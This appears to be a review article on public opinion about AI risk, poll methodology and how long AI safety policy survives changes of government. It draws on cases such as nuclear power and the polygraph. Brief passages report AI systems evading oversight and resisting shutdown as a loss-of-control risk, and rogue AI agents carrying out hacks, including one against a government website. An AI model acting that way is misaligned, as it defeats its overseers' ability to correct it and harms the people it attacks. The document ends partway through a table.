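# Public awareness of AI risk and the political durability of AI safety policy: lessons from other technologies

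## What public support and political durability mean

AI safety policy consists of the laws, government rules and company promises meant to keep artificial intelligence (AI) from doing serious harm. Public concern about such harm has grown since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and by the autumn of 2026 it had become an issue in the US midterm elections. Such concern can help a government adopt a rule. It is harder to tell whether concern can keep the rule in place after a different government takes over, and AI's political history is too short to settle the question. Most of the useful evidence comes from older technologies that people argued about in similar ways, including cars, nuclear power, genetic engineering and the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer.

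### What "AI risk" covers

People who say they fear AI can have different dangers in mind. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) is the most widely backed attempt to sort these dangers. More than 100 experts contributed to it, and 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each named an adviser. According to a summary by IISD, a sustainable-development institute, the report divides the risks into three categories. Malicious use means using AI for crime, manipulation, cyberattacks, or biological and chemical weapons. Malfunctions range from unreliable answers to loss of human control. Systemic risks, such as lost jobs and weakened human autonomy, can arise from wide use even if each system works as intended.

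Loss of control is the least familiar of these. The legal blog Inside Privacy describes it as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, which could happen if they learned to evade oversight, carry out long-term plans and resist shutdown. Experts disagree widely about how likely that is. In February 2026, the report described only early signs of such behaviour. *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (Eastland, 2026) reports that by September, rogue OpenAI agents (systems that act on their own over many steps) had carried out several high-profile hacks, including one against an Australian government website. Human extinction is a possible outcome and has no category of its own. People who warn of it usually have loss of control in mind, and sometimes a deliberately engineered pandemic.

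Public debate covers even more issues. Reuters' *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*, from October 2026, discusses jobs, the fate of humankind, military targeting, and the noisy data centres that push up electricity bills. A voter who wants a quieter neighbourhood and a researcher who fears extinction can therefore both tell a pollster that AI needs stricter regulation, yet want different laws.

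Efforts to make AI safe are of three kinds. Technical researchers look for ways to train, test and monitor AI systems so that they do what their developers intend. Companies make commitments, such as testing a model before release or admitting outside auditors. Legislatures and governments make binding laws. Researchers can find a better way to monitor a model whatever the public thinks, although the method protects nobody unless companies use it. Companies answer to customers and investors as well as to politicians. Law depends directly on people who have to win elections, so public support matters mostly for law and for the commitments that governments may later turn into law.

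### Awareness, worry, priority and support

"The public supports AI safety" can mean at least four things, and a person may hold any one of them without the others.

Awareness means having heard of the risk, and how many people count as aware depends heavily on what they are supposed to have heard of. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), about three-quarters of Americans say they have heard at least a moderate amount about AI in general. The non-profit Existential Risk Observatory uses a much stricter test. Its researchers ask people to list three events that could cause human extinction within a century, and count as aware only those who mention AI unprompted.

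Worry is the expectation of harm, or anxiety about it. A person can know the argument that AI could escape human control and find it silly, or feel uneasy about a child's chatbot without ever having heard that argument.

Priority is how an issue ranks against everything else a person cares about. Political scientists call this salience, and *Quiet politics* (2011) reproduces Pepper Culpepper's definition of it as an issue's "importance to the average voter, relative to other political issues". Two political scientists explain in Good Authority (2024) that attention is limited, so a recession or a pandemic can push an issue down the list even though nobody has solved it or changed their mind about it. Salience is also separate from which side a person takes, since two voters may both rank immigration first and want opposite things.

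Support, finally, is approval of a particular rule, and it tends to be firmer for "regulation" in general than for any specific regulation. Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026) found that a large majority called federal action urgent but split almost evenly on whether the United States should coordinate with other countries. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) likewise found the two US parties close together on keeping AI under human control and much further apart on how much weight to give to competition with other countries. A treaty on AI would require answers to the questions of both coordination and competition.

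Many people who worry about AI or want it regulated more do not treat it as a top political priority. In June 2026, The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reported that 27% of voters thought extinction from AI likely, but only 6% placed AI among their top two issues. In Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), two-thirds of respondents wanted more regulation, but only about a fifth put AI among the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on.

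Such gaps matter to politicians because a majority that ranks an issue low will rarely punish them over it. Good Authority cites US gun control as an example. Polls show majority support, but bills fail against opposition from a smaller group of voters who care intensely. Political scientists call such a group an issue public, and its members vote, donate and write letters about that one issue.

### Restraint, durability and three ways to fail

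A restraint policy is a rule that forbids, delays, limits or sets conditions on developing or using a technology. Examples include a ban on a class of experiments, a licence requirement and a duty to test a product before sale. Public funding for safety research is not a restraint policy. A policy is durable if it stays in force and keeps its effect after the people who made it leave power.

Calling a policy publicly supported or politically durable does not imply approval of it, because bad restrictions can last too. After the Second World War, the US Congress made whole categories of nuclear knowledge secret by default, and that principle is still law. *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, written by historians for Issues in Science and Technology, argues that the secrecy did little to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, strained relations with Britain, and gave officials a way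 to silence critics.

The definition of durability has two parts because policies fail in different ways. The most obvious is formal repeal by the people with authority over a rule. In 1996, for example, Congress ended a federal programme of cash aid to poor families that dated from the 1930s and replaced it with a less generous one.

Weakening removes parts of a rule but leaves the rest in force. Patashnik's *Reforms at Risk* followed major US reforms after their passage, in fields from farm subsidies to emissions trading. Some eroded without any dramatic reversal. Speaking to the Niskanen Center in 2021, Patashnik gave the example of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law. It survived a decade of attack but lost its requirement that individuals buy insurance and several of the cost controls that its economists had thought most important. Opponents who lose the vote on a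 law can also challenge it in court or lobby over how an agency applies it.

A policy can also remain law but have no effect. In the 1990s Congress stopped funding its own Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised members on new technologies, without repealing the act that created it. A rule can lose its effect without any vote if the technology spreads to places the rule doesn't cover. From the 1920s US judges largely kept the polygraph, or lie detector, out of trials. That restriction held, but employers adopted the machine anyway. Issues in Science and Technology cites a 1983 estimate of more than a million tests a year for hiring purposes outside the federal government. AI rules seem especially vulnerable to this kind of failure when they depend on a fixed technical threshold. Leicht's *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* points to proposals that would have applied above a fixed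 amount of training computation, or paused development at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. It argues that a movement built around either would have an unworkable demand today.

Durability matters for AI because many safety proposals concern systems more capable than any now on sale. If those systems are five or ten years away, a rule that lasts only one four-year presidential term may end before they exist. Control of Congress can change even sooner, every two years. A US law's risk of repeal also rises for roughly its first decade, according to the research that Patashnik reviewed in Washington Monthly (2020). Someone who expects such systems within a year or two has less need for durability at first, and more for speed. But the systems would presumably stay in use after they arrived, so a rule would have to last beyond their first year to be much of a safeguard.

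### Who can undo what

How easily a new government can drop a policy depends first on the policy's legal form. The table shows how this works in the United States, where the largest AI companies are.

| Instrument | Who makes it | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitment | A company, often at a government's urging | The company, at any time |
| Executive order (a president's instruction to the federal government) | The president | Any later president, alone |
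| Agency rule | A federal agency, using powers that a statute gives it | The agency, usually after a new round of public comment; a court; or Congress and the president, by a fast procedure if the rule is recent |
| Appropriations rider (a condition attached to a spending law) | Congress and the president | Nobody needs to act: it normally lapses with the spending law unless Congress renews it |
| Statute | Congress and the president | Congress, by a new law that usually needs 60 of the 100 senators to get past a filibuster; or a court that finds it unconstitutional |
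| Treaty | The president, with the consent of two-thirds of the senators voting | In practice the president alone, by giving notice; other countries can leave too |

The main US federal response to public alarm in 2026 belongs in the top row. On 29 September the leaders of several large AI companies signed an accord with President Trump under which they would use independent auditors, set up board committees to read the audits, and monitor their models during training and use. Trump called it "morally binding". Outlook India's *Trump Says AI Deal Is ‘Morally Binding’, Urges Tech Giants To ‘Self-Police’* explains that a company that breaks the accord may suffer with investors or the press, but commits no offence and pays no fine. The text does state that it may make sense to write some of the measures into law later. An executive order has more force inside the government but is hardly more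 durable. Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 order on AI when he returned to office.

Two rows in the table, treaties and statutes, are less secure than they look. Treaties are among the easier instruments to leave, although they are the hardest to make. President George W. Bush withdrew the United States from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty without a vote in Congress. Statutes are vulnerable where they involve taxes or spending, because the Senate can change those provisions by a simple majority under a special budget procedure, which Congress used in 2017 to cancel the penalty for going without health insurance. States can pass their own statutes, which a later governor cannot simply revoke, but Congress can pre-empt them with a national law that displaces state law on the same subject.

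A policy's legal form determines how hard it is to undo, but not whether anyone will want to make the effort. The disagreement over public opinion starts with that second question.

### Two positions on the public

For about a decade, donors worried about AI spent hundreds of millions of dollars to persuade elite institutions to take the danger seriously. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes how this spending produced a supply of trained people for AI companies, universities, think tanks and the federal government. Advocates now disagree about whether that was enough.

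The insider position is that expert and government work can succeed without mass public support. Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, defended this position in September 2025, arguing that people join a movement for a broad idea and a few specific demands, and treat a change of demand as betrayal. Useful AI policy has to keep changing because the technology does. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to car design to speed limits because everyone could count the deaths, but nobody can observe a fall in the chance of extinction. Leicht expects a popular movement to get stuck on outdated demands or drift towards easier causes, and to give opponents a reason to dismiss sincere public support as bought by donors.

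Medicine provides some evidence for the general worry. In *Silent Regulators and Noisy Firms*, Onoda and Benoit studied drug regulation in France, Japan and the United Kingdom, drawing on about 150 interviews. They found that agencies that were well insulated from business when few people were paying attention became much more exposed to political interference once companies turned an issue into a public controversy.

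The opposing view, the public-base position, is that safety policy cannot last without broad support. In Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, published in spring 2026, the organiser Alex McCoy argues that AI safety will never match the industry's money and influence "unless it is allied to constituencies who can lend their power together". McCoy says that Congress will legislate in any case and that the groups that take part will shape the result. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) makes a scholarly case for mobilising at least some parts of the public, though it expresses doubt about whether talking about extinction is the way to do it.

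This position rests on a theory of business power. Culpepper (2021) argues in *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* that companies do best in "quiet politics", where few voters are paying attention and officials depend on the companies' expertise. Groups with less money can win on issues that draw public attention. An older study by Mark Smith, described in American Affairs, fits the theory. It found that across more than two thousand issues, the US Chamber of Commerce tended to lose unless public opinion was on its side. Quiet politics can also work for other groups, and Culpepper cites research on Danish trade unions, which have used the same closed-door methods successfully. AI safety experts might do the same if officials continue to defer to experts.

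The two camps disagree less than their slogans suggest. Leicht credits unorganised public opposition with helping to persuade 99 senators to strike down a proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws, and favours small groups with narrow causes, such as artists concerned about copyright. Much of the argument on both sides is also about getting a policy adopted rather than keeping it. Patashnik told the Niskanen Center that opinion polls at the time of passage are poor predictors of whether a policy will last, and that organised groups with a stake in the policy usually matter more. Those groups need not be large or popular. They may be companies that have already spent money on complying and do not want a competitor exempted.

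The fact that a rule outlasted a hostile government is weak evidence for either position by itself. It would support the insider position if hardly anyone outside the field had been paying attention, and the public-base position if the new government wanted to scrap the rule but backed off for fear of voters. If an industry had come to profit from the rule, neither position may explain why it survived.

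## How people form a view of AI risk

Hardly anyone can judge the dangers of AI from technical evidence, and nobody has lived through the worst of them. People therefore rely on indirect cues, such as how frightening the hazard feels, what the news covers most, whom they trust, and how their own chatbot behaves. Most of what researchers know about these cues comes from studies of older hazards. The cues matter for politics because opinions based on years of experience are more likely to last than those based on a week of headlines, which may fade long before the next election.

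### Dread and unfamiliarity

In the 1970s the psychologist Paul Slovic and several colleagues began asking ordinary people to rate dozens of hazards, including pesticides, motorcycles and nuclear power, on qualities such as how new or controllable they seemed. In his article *Perception of Risk* (1987), Slovic reported that two groups of related qualities, dread and unfamiliarity, accounted for much of the pattern in the ratings. A hazard arouses dread if it seems uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal and unfair in whom it hits. It counts as unfamiliar if it is new, invisible, poorly understood by scientists, or slow to show its effects. People wanted stricter regulation of the hazards they dreaded more. Experts' risk ratings mostly tracked expected deaths per year. Members of the League of Women Voters, a US civic group, ranked nuclear power the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies,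 while experts ranked it twentieth.

An AI system that escapes human control would score high on nearly all of these qualities. Slovic's work therefore predicts strong demand for regulation well before there are deaths to count, and opinion in 2026 fits that prediction. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, 86% of Americans supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. Slovic's work is less accurate in predicting what people fear most. In the same poll, 52% worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity, and only 33% worried more about AI agents acting on their own.

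Everyday AI is a different sort of hazard in Slovic's terms, because people choose to use it, find it useful and see it make mostly small mistakes. How people answer a poll may depend on whether the question makes them think of a homework helper or a machine that nobody can switch off.

### News and prominent voices

Slovic's ratings help explain why people fear some hazards more than others, but not why fear of the same hazard rises and falls. In 1988 Roger Kasperson, Slovic and others proposed an explanation they called the social amplification of risk. News organisations, government agencies and campaign groups pass on reports of an event, and each can make it seem larger or smaller. The public responds to the event as reported, for instance by demanding regulation, and the response can cost more than the event itself. The usual example is the 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island,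 which killed nobody directly but led to stricter rules and higher costs for the whole nuclear industry.

This predicts that attention to AI risk will follow vivid stories more than expert statements. Search data in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* fit the prediction. In May 2023, hundreds of researchers and executives, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a statement that ranked extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Searches for "AI extinction" still stayed extremely low. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when the press covered suicides linked to chatbots. Search data can show that people were curious, but not what they concluded.

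People also take cues from politicians, experts and other prominent figures. The political scientist John Zaller gave the standard account of these elite cues in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). Zaller argued that people have no settled opinion on most issues. They hear some of the arguments, reject those that clash with their existing loyalties, and answer surveys based on whatever comes to mind at the time. If he is right, the people who follow the news most closely will move furthest towards the shared view when prominent figures agree. When those figures split by party, attentive people will follow their own side and their opinions will diverge, while inattentive people will barely change because they hear little of the argument.

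For most of AI's short political history, the cues people received about its risks conflicted, but not clearly along party lines. In a large 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction or similar disempowerment was 5% and the mean was 16%, so a minority must have been far more worried than the rest. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* answers "our survey suggests not", and quotes researchers who worry more about what people will do with AI.

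Zaller would expect opinion to be scattered under those conditions, and it was. Clearer Thinking found in a US study from October 2025 that demographic characteristics explained only 8% of the variation in people's concern, and that political alignment had no significant effect on overall concern. Germany may have been different. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) analysed a telephone survey of 1,506 people from June 2023 and found that support for legal requirements on AI depended strongly on political leaning and on whether people thought the EU's planned law was adequate.

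In a Quinnipiac University poll, nearly three-quarters of Americans said they had little or no trust in company leaders. When these leaders warn about AI, people may discount the warning because they distrust the speaker, or they may find it more believable because it seems to go against the speaker's own interest. Polls have not separated these reactions.

### Using the technology

Using AI could make people either more or less worried about its risks. Slovic's work suggests that people find a technology less threatening once it is familiar. But regular use might also teach people how capable AI has become, or how often it goes wrong.

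So far, people who are more familiar with AI have tended to worry about it more. In an early YouGov poll, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of people who never used them. In a March 2026 Quinnipiac University Poll, half of the people who said they knew "a great deal" about AI were very concerned about it, compared with 31% of those who said they knew "hardly anything". But more than half of the people who knew little were also not excited about AI at all, so they may have had weaker feelings about the whole subject.

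Americans' use of AI and their concern about it have also risen together. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share who had used AI to research something rose from 37% to 51%, and the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55%. Members of Generation Z reported knowing the most about AI and were the most pessimistic about jobs, with 81% expecting there to be fewer.

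These figures are evidence against the hope, common in the industry, that people will worry less about AI once they try it. They don't prove that use causes worry, because heavy users are younger and probably read more about AI, and two trends can rise together for unrelated reasons.

### What a text or a talk can change

Experiments give firmer evidence, because researchers choose what each person reads. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether describing AI in human terms, such as writing that a model "thinks", changes how people see it. The researchers recruited Americans through Prolific, which pays people to take part in studies, and kept the 815 who passed a reading test. Each person answered questions, read a packet of articles, and answered again. The human-sounding wording made little or no difference to their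 answers.

A separate group of 97 read a "Doomsday" packet, which contained excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks and other severe harms from AI. Afterwards, this group viewed AI's effect on society more negatively and had less faith in safety testing. Hou and colleagues report Bayes factors, which measure how many times more likely the answers would be if views had changed than if they hadn't. The factor was about 147,000 for the effect on society and 37 for safety testing, but these figures don't show how large either change was.

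Although the packet was about catastrophe, the results on whether humans might lose control of AI were inconclusive. The result on safety testing is also weaker than it looks, because the researchers asked different questions about it before and after people read the packet. They also compared the Doomsday readers only with their own earlier answers, rather than with a group that had read something else.

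In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried to make remote risks feel personal. They built software that asks about a person's circumstances and then helps that person write a story in which a policy failure disrupts their own life. In one experiment, with 1,007 people, the story was about a 14-month wait for a specialist after cuts to medical training grants. In another, with 894 people, it was about a cyberattack on satellites. The researchers randomly assigned people to write such a story, read a ready-made one on the same subject, or use the software to write about something irrelevant, such as meeting a celebrity.

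The table gives the effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small and one of 0.8 is large.

| Effect of writing a personal story | Compared with reading a story | Compared with irrelevant writing |
|---|---|---|
| Science funding: how close the risk felt | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| Science funding: policy attitudes | 0.16 | 0.10 (not significant) |
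| Satellite security: how close the risk felt | 0.38 | 0.90 |
| Satellite security: policy attitudes | 0.54 | 0.67 |

Both risks came to feel closer by about the same amount, but only satellite security gained much political support. Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected this because science funding divides people more. They also changed the attitude questions between the two experiments, which may explain part of the difference. In the science funding experiment, people who had known little about the subject changed their attitudes, while those who knew more hardly did. Neither experiment was about AI risk, but if the pattern carries over, personal stories would persuade people most while AI is still a new political issue, and less as people settle on a view.

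At a public event at Harvard University on 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a 13-minute talk arguing that advanced AI threatens extinction. The physicist Greg Kestin then put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the answers of 89 people who completed a survey both before and after the event. Their median estimate of the probability that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies went ahead largely unimpeded rose from 50% to 70%.

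That jump overstates the change, because people chose from seven ranges and the median moved from the range around 50% to the next one up. The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people gave the same answer both times. Those who had heard only a little about the subject moved most. Nine of these 15 people raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it.

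The audience had also chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and began with a median estimate ten times that of the AI researchers surveyed in 2023. There was no control group, and the speaker was one of the two people who reported the results. Although the answers were anonymous, some people may have felt they ought to agree with an argument they had just listened to for an hour. The study had no follow-up, so nobody knows whether the new estimates lasted a month. It is reasonable evidence that one good event can change newcomers' estimates for an evening, but weak evidence of any broader or longer effect.

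### The warnings of September 2026

In September 2026 the American public heard a version of the same argument. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, Coxon warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and stayed there, personally estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10%. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then wrote in favour of a slowdown, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI agreed that it was time to pace development. President Trump disagreed, and on 14 September called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported.

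Pollsters began surveying the public immediately. A Politico poll of 2,064 adults from 13 to 15 September found that 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity and another 20% saw a significant risk. Almost half wanted a pause in development. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on interviews from 16 to 18 September, found that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people, but very few wanted to stop AI completely. In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported growing worry in the week of the warnings.

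A single poll taken during a burst of news cannot show what the news changed. If Zaller is right, it will also exaggerate lasting opinion, because people answer from what they have just heard. A better test is to repeat a question that pollsters asked in the same words before the news, but Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* points out that such data are rare for AI. Quinnipiac has repeated its question about harm in daily life, Pew Research Center (2026) has repeated one about jobs, and YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares answers about extinction three years apart.

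| Repeated question, US adults | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac University Poll) | 44% in April 2025, 55% in March 2026 | 53% in late September 2026 |
| AI will mean fewer US jobs over 20 years (Pew Research Center) | 64% in 2024 | 71% in June 2026 |
| Concerned that AI will end humanity, liberals (YouGov) | 42% in 2023 | 61% in 2026 |
| Concerned that AI will end humanity, conservatives (YouGov) | 45% in 2023 | 44% in 2026 |

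General sentiment hardly moved in September. The two-point fall since March is well within the margin of error, and the large rise came in the year before. The public was already growing more negative about AI before insiders issued their warnings. Pew's figures predate those warnings, as does the growing concern among young adults that *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reported in August.

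Quinnipiac's question is an imperfect test, however, because Quinnipiac asked about daily life and the insiders were warning about extinction. Someone could come to fear extinction and still find AI as useful at work as before. In the same September poll, 73% of Americans were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, but the poll included no earlier figure for comparison.

Answers to the extinction question did change, but only among liberals. The two measurements were too far apart in time to show how much of the 19-point rise, if any, occurred in September.

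Earlier polls at least narrow down when the rise happened. In April 2023, 46% of Americans chose one of the two most worried answers when YouGov (2023) asked about AI ending the human race. In November, after company leaders had signed the extinction statement, YouGov found 43%. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports 36% from a late 2024 survey with nearly the same wording. The industry's first major warning therefore had no visible effect on the polls six months later, and most of the later rise among liberals probably happened in 2025 and 2026. By then far more people had used AI, and they had heard much more about it.

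### Leading with extinction or with everyday harms

Advocates of AI safety have argued since 2023 about what to talk about first. One complaint is that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. A 2023 *Nature* editorial, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, urged people to "[s]top talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

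Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this complaint in three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people recruited through Prolific. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Participants saw five news headlines with opening sentences about AI's threat to humanity, its present harms, or its benefits. A control group saw none. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes and, in the later experiments, how likely and how serious those outcomes were.

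Reading headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Concern about present harms did not fall consistently. The closest result to a distraction effect was in the second experiment, where people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That difference just missed statistical significance after correcting for the number of tests, and the larger third experiment found a small difference in the opposite direction. In every group, people thought present harms were more likely than extinction.

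Hoes and Gilardi's experiments make it hard to argue that members of the public forget about bias or jobs when somebody mentions extinction. But *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes too far in concluding that the claim of distraction "simply is not true". The experiments measured what individuals thought after reading a few headlines. Critics of extinction talk also worry about how newspapers use their space and how legislators use their time, and both are limited in a way that a person's capacity for worry may not be.

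Some campaigners who take extinction seriously also object to opening with it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* gives three psychological reasons: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers unconnected to their own lives. The study, some of whose authors work for campaigning organisations, tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Participants repeatedly saw four messages at a time and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and messages about extinction did worst overall.

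This method ranks messages against each other, so it cannot measure whether even the top-ranked message would lead anyone to act. Because each theme has only three messages, one clumsy sentence can lower the score for the whole theme, as one about a chatbot therapist did for mental health.

Social Change Lab's *How to mobilize people on AI risk* set out plans for randomised experiments on the same problem. In the resulting trial of 3,467 British adults, extinction again came last on an index of willingness to act, scoring 14 out of 100. Environmental harms came first, and jobs scored a middling 58. Extinction has therefore performed poorly in studies in two countries, but the studies support different alternatives to it.

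The case for talking about extinction anyway is that many people have not yet thought it through. Wilson, who favours public outreach, cites a survey in which 67% of Americans thought AI at least moderately likely to become more intelligent than humans, while 72% worried little or not at all about it. On this view, people already accept that AI could surpass them and need someone to explain what might follow. The newcomers at Harvard and the Doomsday readers offer some support, since both groups became more worried after hearing or reading a long argument. But few voters will listen for an hour, or read a packet of articles, without being paid.

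Much of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. An extinction message can make people think a catastrophe is more plausible and still be a poor way to get them to sign a petition. The case for leading with jobs or children is also incomplete, because none of these experiments tested whether people recruited that way would go on to support rules for the most advanced systems. In focus groups for *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, people cared a great deal about losing work to AI but often saw retraining as their own responsibility, so concern about jobs may not even lead to political demands. The message test also predates the agent hacks and resignations of 2026, which gave Americans something more concrete to picture when they hear that AI might get out of control.

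## How polls measure concern about AI

In one 2026 poll, 27% of US voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. In another, 73% of US adults were concerned that it could threaten human survival. Both figures can be right, because a poll result depends on who answered, how the pollster adjusted the sample, and exactly what question was asked. The reported margin of error covers only part of the uncertainty.

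### From a sample to a percentage

The most reliable polls use a probability sample, in which the pollster draws people at random from a list covering nearly the whole population. AP-NORC's *Survey Methodology* (2026) describes a common method. NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, selects US households at random, each with a known chance of being chosen, and recruits them to a standing panel by post, email, telephone or a visit. Live interviewers for the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) call random landline and mobile numbers.

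Opt-in panels are cheaper because anyone can sign up, but volunteers may differ from everyone else in ways nobody has measured, and some answer carelessly. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) gives an example. In an opt-in poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, but only 3% did when Pew put the same question to its randomly recruited panel.

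Polling on AI may have a milder version of the same problem. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), from the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours stricter AI rules, surveyed 1,007 likely voters through opt-in panels in June. Overall, 56% were more concerned than excited about AI, close to Pew's 52%. But concern rose steeply with age, from 41% of voters under 35 to 73% of those aged 65 or over. Probability polls suggest the opposite pattern. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's summer survey, 47% of adults under 30 expected AI to affect the country badly, compared with 30% of those 65 and over. The questions differ, and young people who plan to vote are not typical of their age group, but a reversal that large is still a good reason to distrust the opt-in poll's age figures.

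No sample matches the population exactly, so pollsters weight the answers. If graduates make up 40% of adults but 60% of a sample, the pollster counts each graduate as 40/60, or about 0.67, and each non-graduate as 60/40, or 1.5. Weighting corrects only for the characteristics the pollster weights by. If people who like online surveys are also more relaxed about AI than others of the same age, education and party, weighting by those three characteristics won't remove the resulting error.

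The margin of error describes how far a result might be off because chance decided who was in the sample. At the usual 95% level, the formula is:

margin = 1.96 × √(d × p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Here *n* is the number of people interviewed and *p* is the share giving an answer. Pollsters usually set *p* at 0.5, which gives the largest margin. The design effect, *d*, measures the precision lost through weighting and the sampling method. The Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed 1,320 people and reports a design effect of 1.67. Multiplying 1.67 by 0.25 and dividing by 1,320 gives about 0.000316. The square root is 0.0178, and multiplying that by 1.96 gives a margin of error of 0.035, or 3.5 percentage points. Without the design effect the margin would be 2.7 points, so the 1,320 interviews give about as much information as 790 from a simple random sample.

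A change between two polls has a wider margin of error than either poll alone, because both polls contain error. Between late winter and summer, the share of Americans who told the Annenberg Public Policy Center that the government had done too little to regulate AI rose from 65% to 68%. The 95% range for that change runs from a fall of 2 points to a rise of 7, so there may have been no rise. Opposition to new data centres nearby rose by 12 points, with a range of 7 to 17, which is too large to explain by chance.

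Opt-in pollsters print margins too. These are harder to justify, since the formula assumes a random draw that never took place.

### What the margin leaves out

A poll's margin of error does not account for how the question is worded. Interviewing four times as many people halves the margin, but it does not reduce the bias from a misleading question.

A common problem is that polls offer no neutral answer. In an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters, 57% thought the costs of AI outweighed its benefits and 34% thought the opposite, leaving 9% who took neither side (The Washington Times, 2026). When the same voters were asked for their overall view of AI, 46% were negative and 26% favourable, leaving 28% who were neither. The two questions don't mean quite the same thing, but some of the 57% probably had no strong feelings and chose a side because they had to.

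Some people will also agree with almost any reasonable-sounding statement. GovAI's *Topline questionnaire*, from an early survey of 2,000 Americans, randomly gave each person one of three statements, which said that careful management was needed for AI, for robots, or for both. Between 81% and 85% agreed, whichever statement they saw. People may sincerely believe all three, but similar agreement regardless of the subject is weak evidence of their views on AI in particular. In July 2026, University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* reported that 69.5% of Americans expected harmful unintended outcomes from using AI in science and technology. That figure can mislead if quoted alone, because 51.7% also expected valuable unintended outcomes.

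The order of questions and answers can also affect poll results. A question about AI and weapons can influence the answer to the next question, and people may favour whichever option they see first. Pollsters usually address the second problem by varying the order of the options. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), for example, alternates whether "more excited" or "more concerned" comes first, so that neither option benefits more from its position.

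Finally, as Zaller argued, people often make up their answers on the spot. Polls on who should regulate AI, for example, got different answers when they offered different options. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether the federal government or the states should take the lead, 52% chose the federal government, 15% chose the states, and 33% were unsure. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*, from December 2025, offered more options, and the tech industry came first with 28%, followed by the states with 26% and Congress with 24%. A legislator could use the first poll to argue for federal control and the second to argue that few people want it.

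These answers are partly stable, though. The Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed 1,241 people twice, about four months apart, and measured the correlation between their first and second answers. A correlation of 1 would mean that everyone kept the same position relative to everyone else, and 0 would mean that the first answers did not help predict the second. The correlation was 0.64 for AI's expected impact on the country and 0.55 for local data centres. It was also only 0.56 for how much people had heard about AI, which is more a matter of fact than opinion, so some of the instability is ordinary survey noise.

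### Four polls on human extinction

Four US polls from 2026 show how much these choices matter. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports the ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos results, and The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reports Politico's. Quinnipiac's question is quoted exactly, but the published accounts of the other three polls paraphrase theirs.

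| Poll | Sample and dates | Question | Answers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Argument | 3,008 registered voters, 29 May–3 June | Whether AI will make humanity extinct | Likely | 27% |
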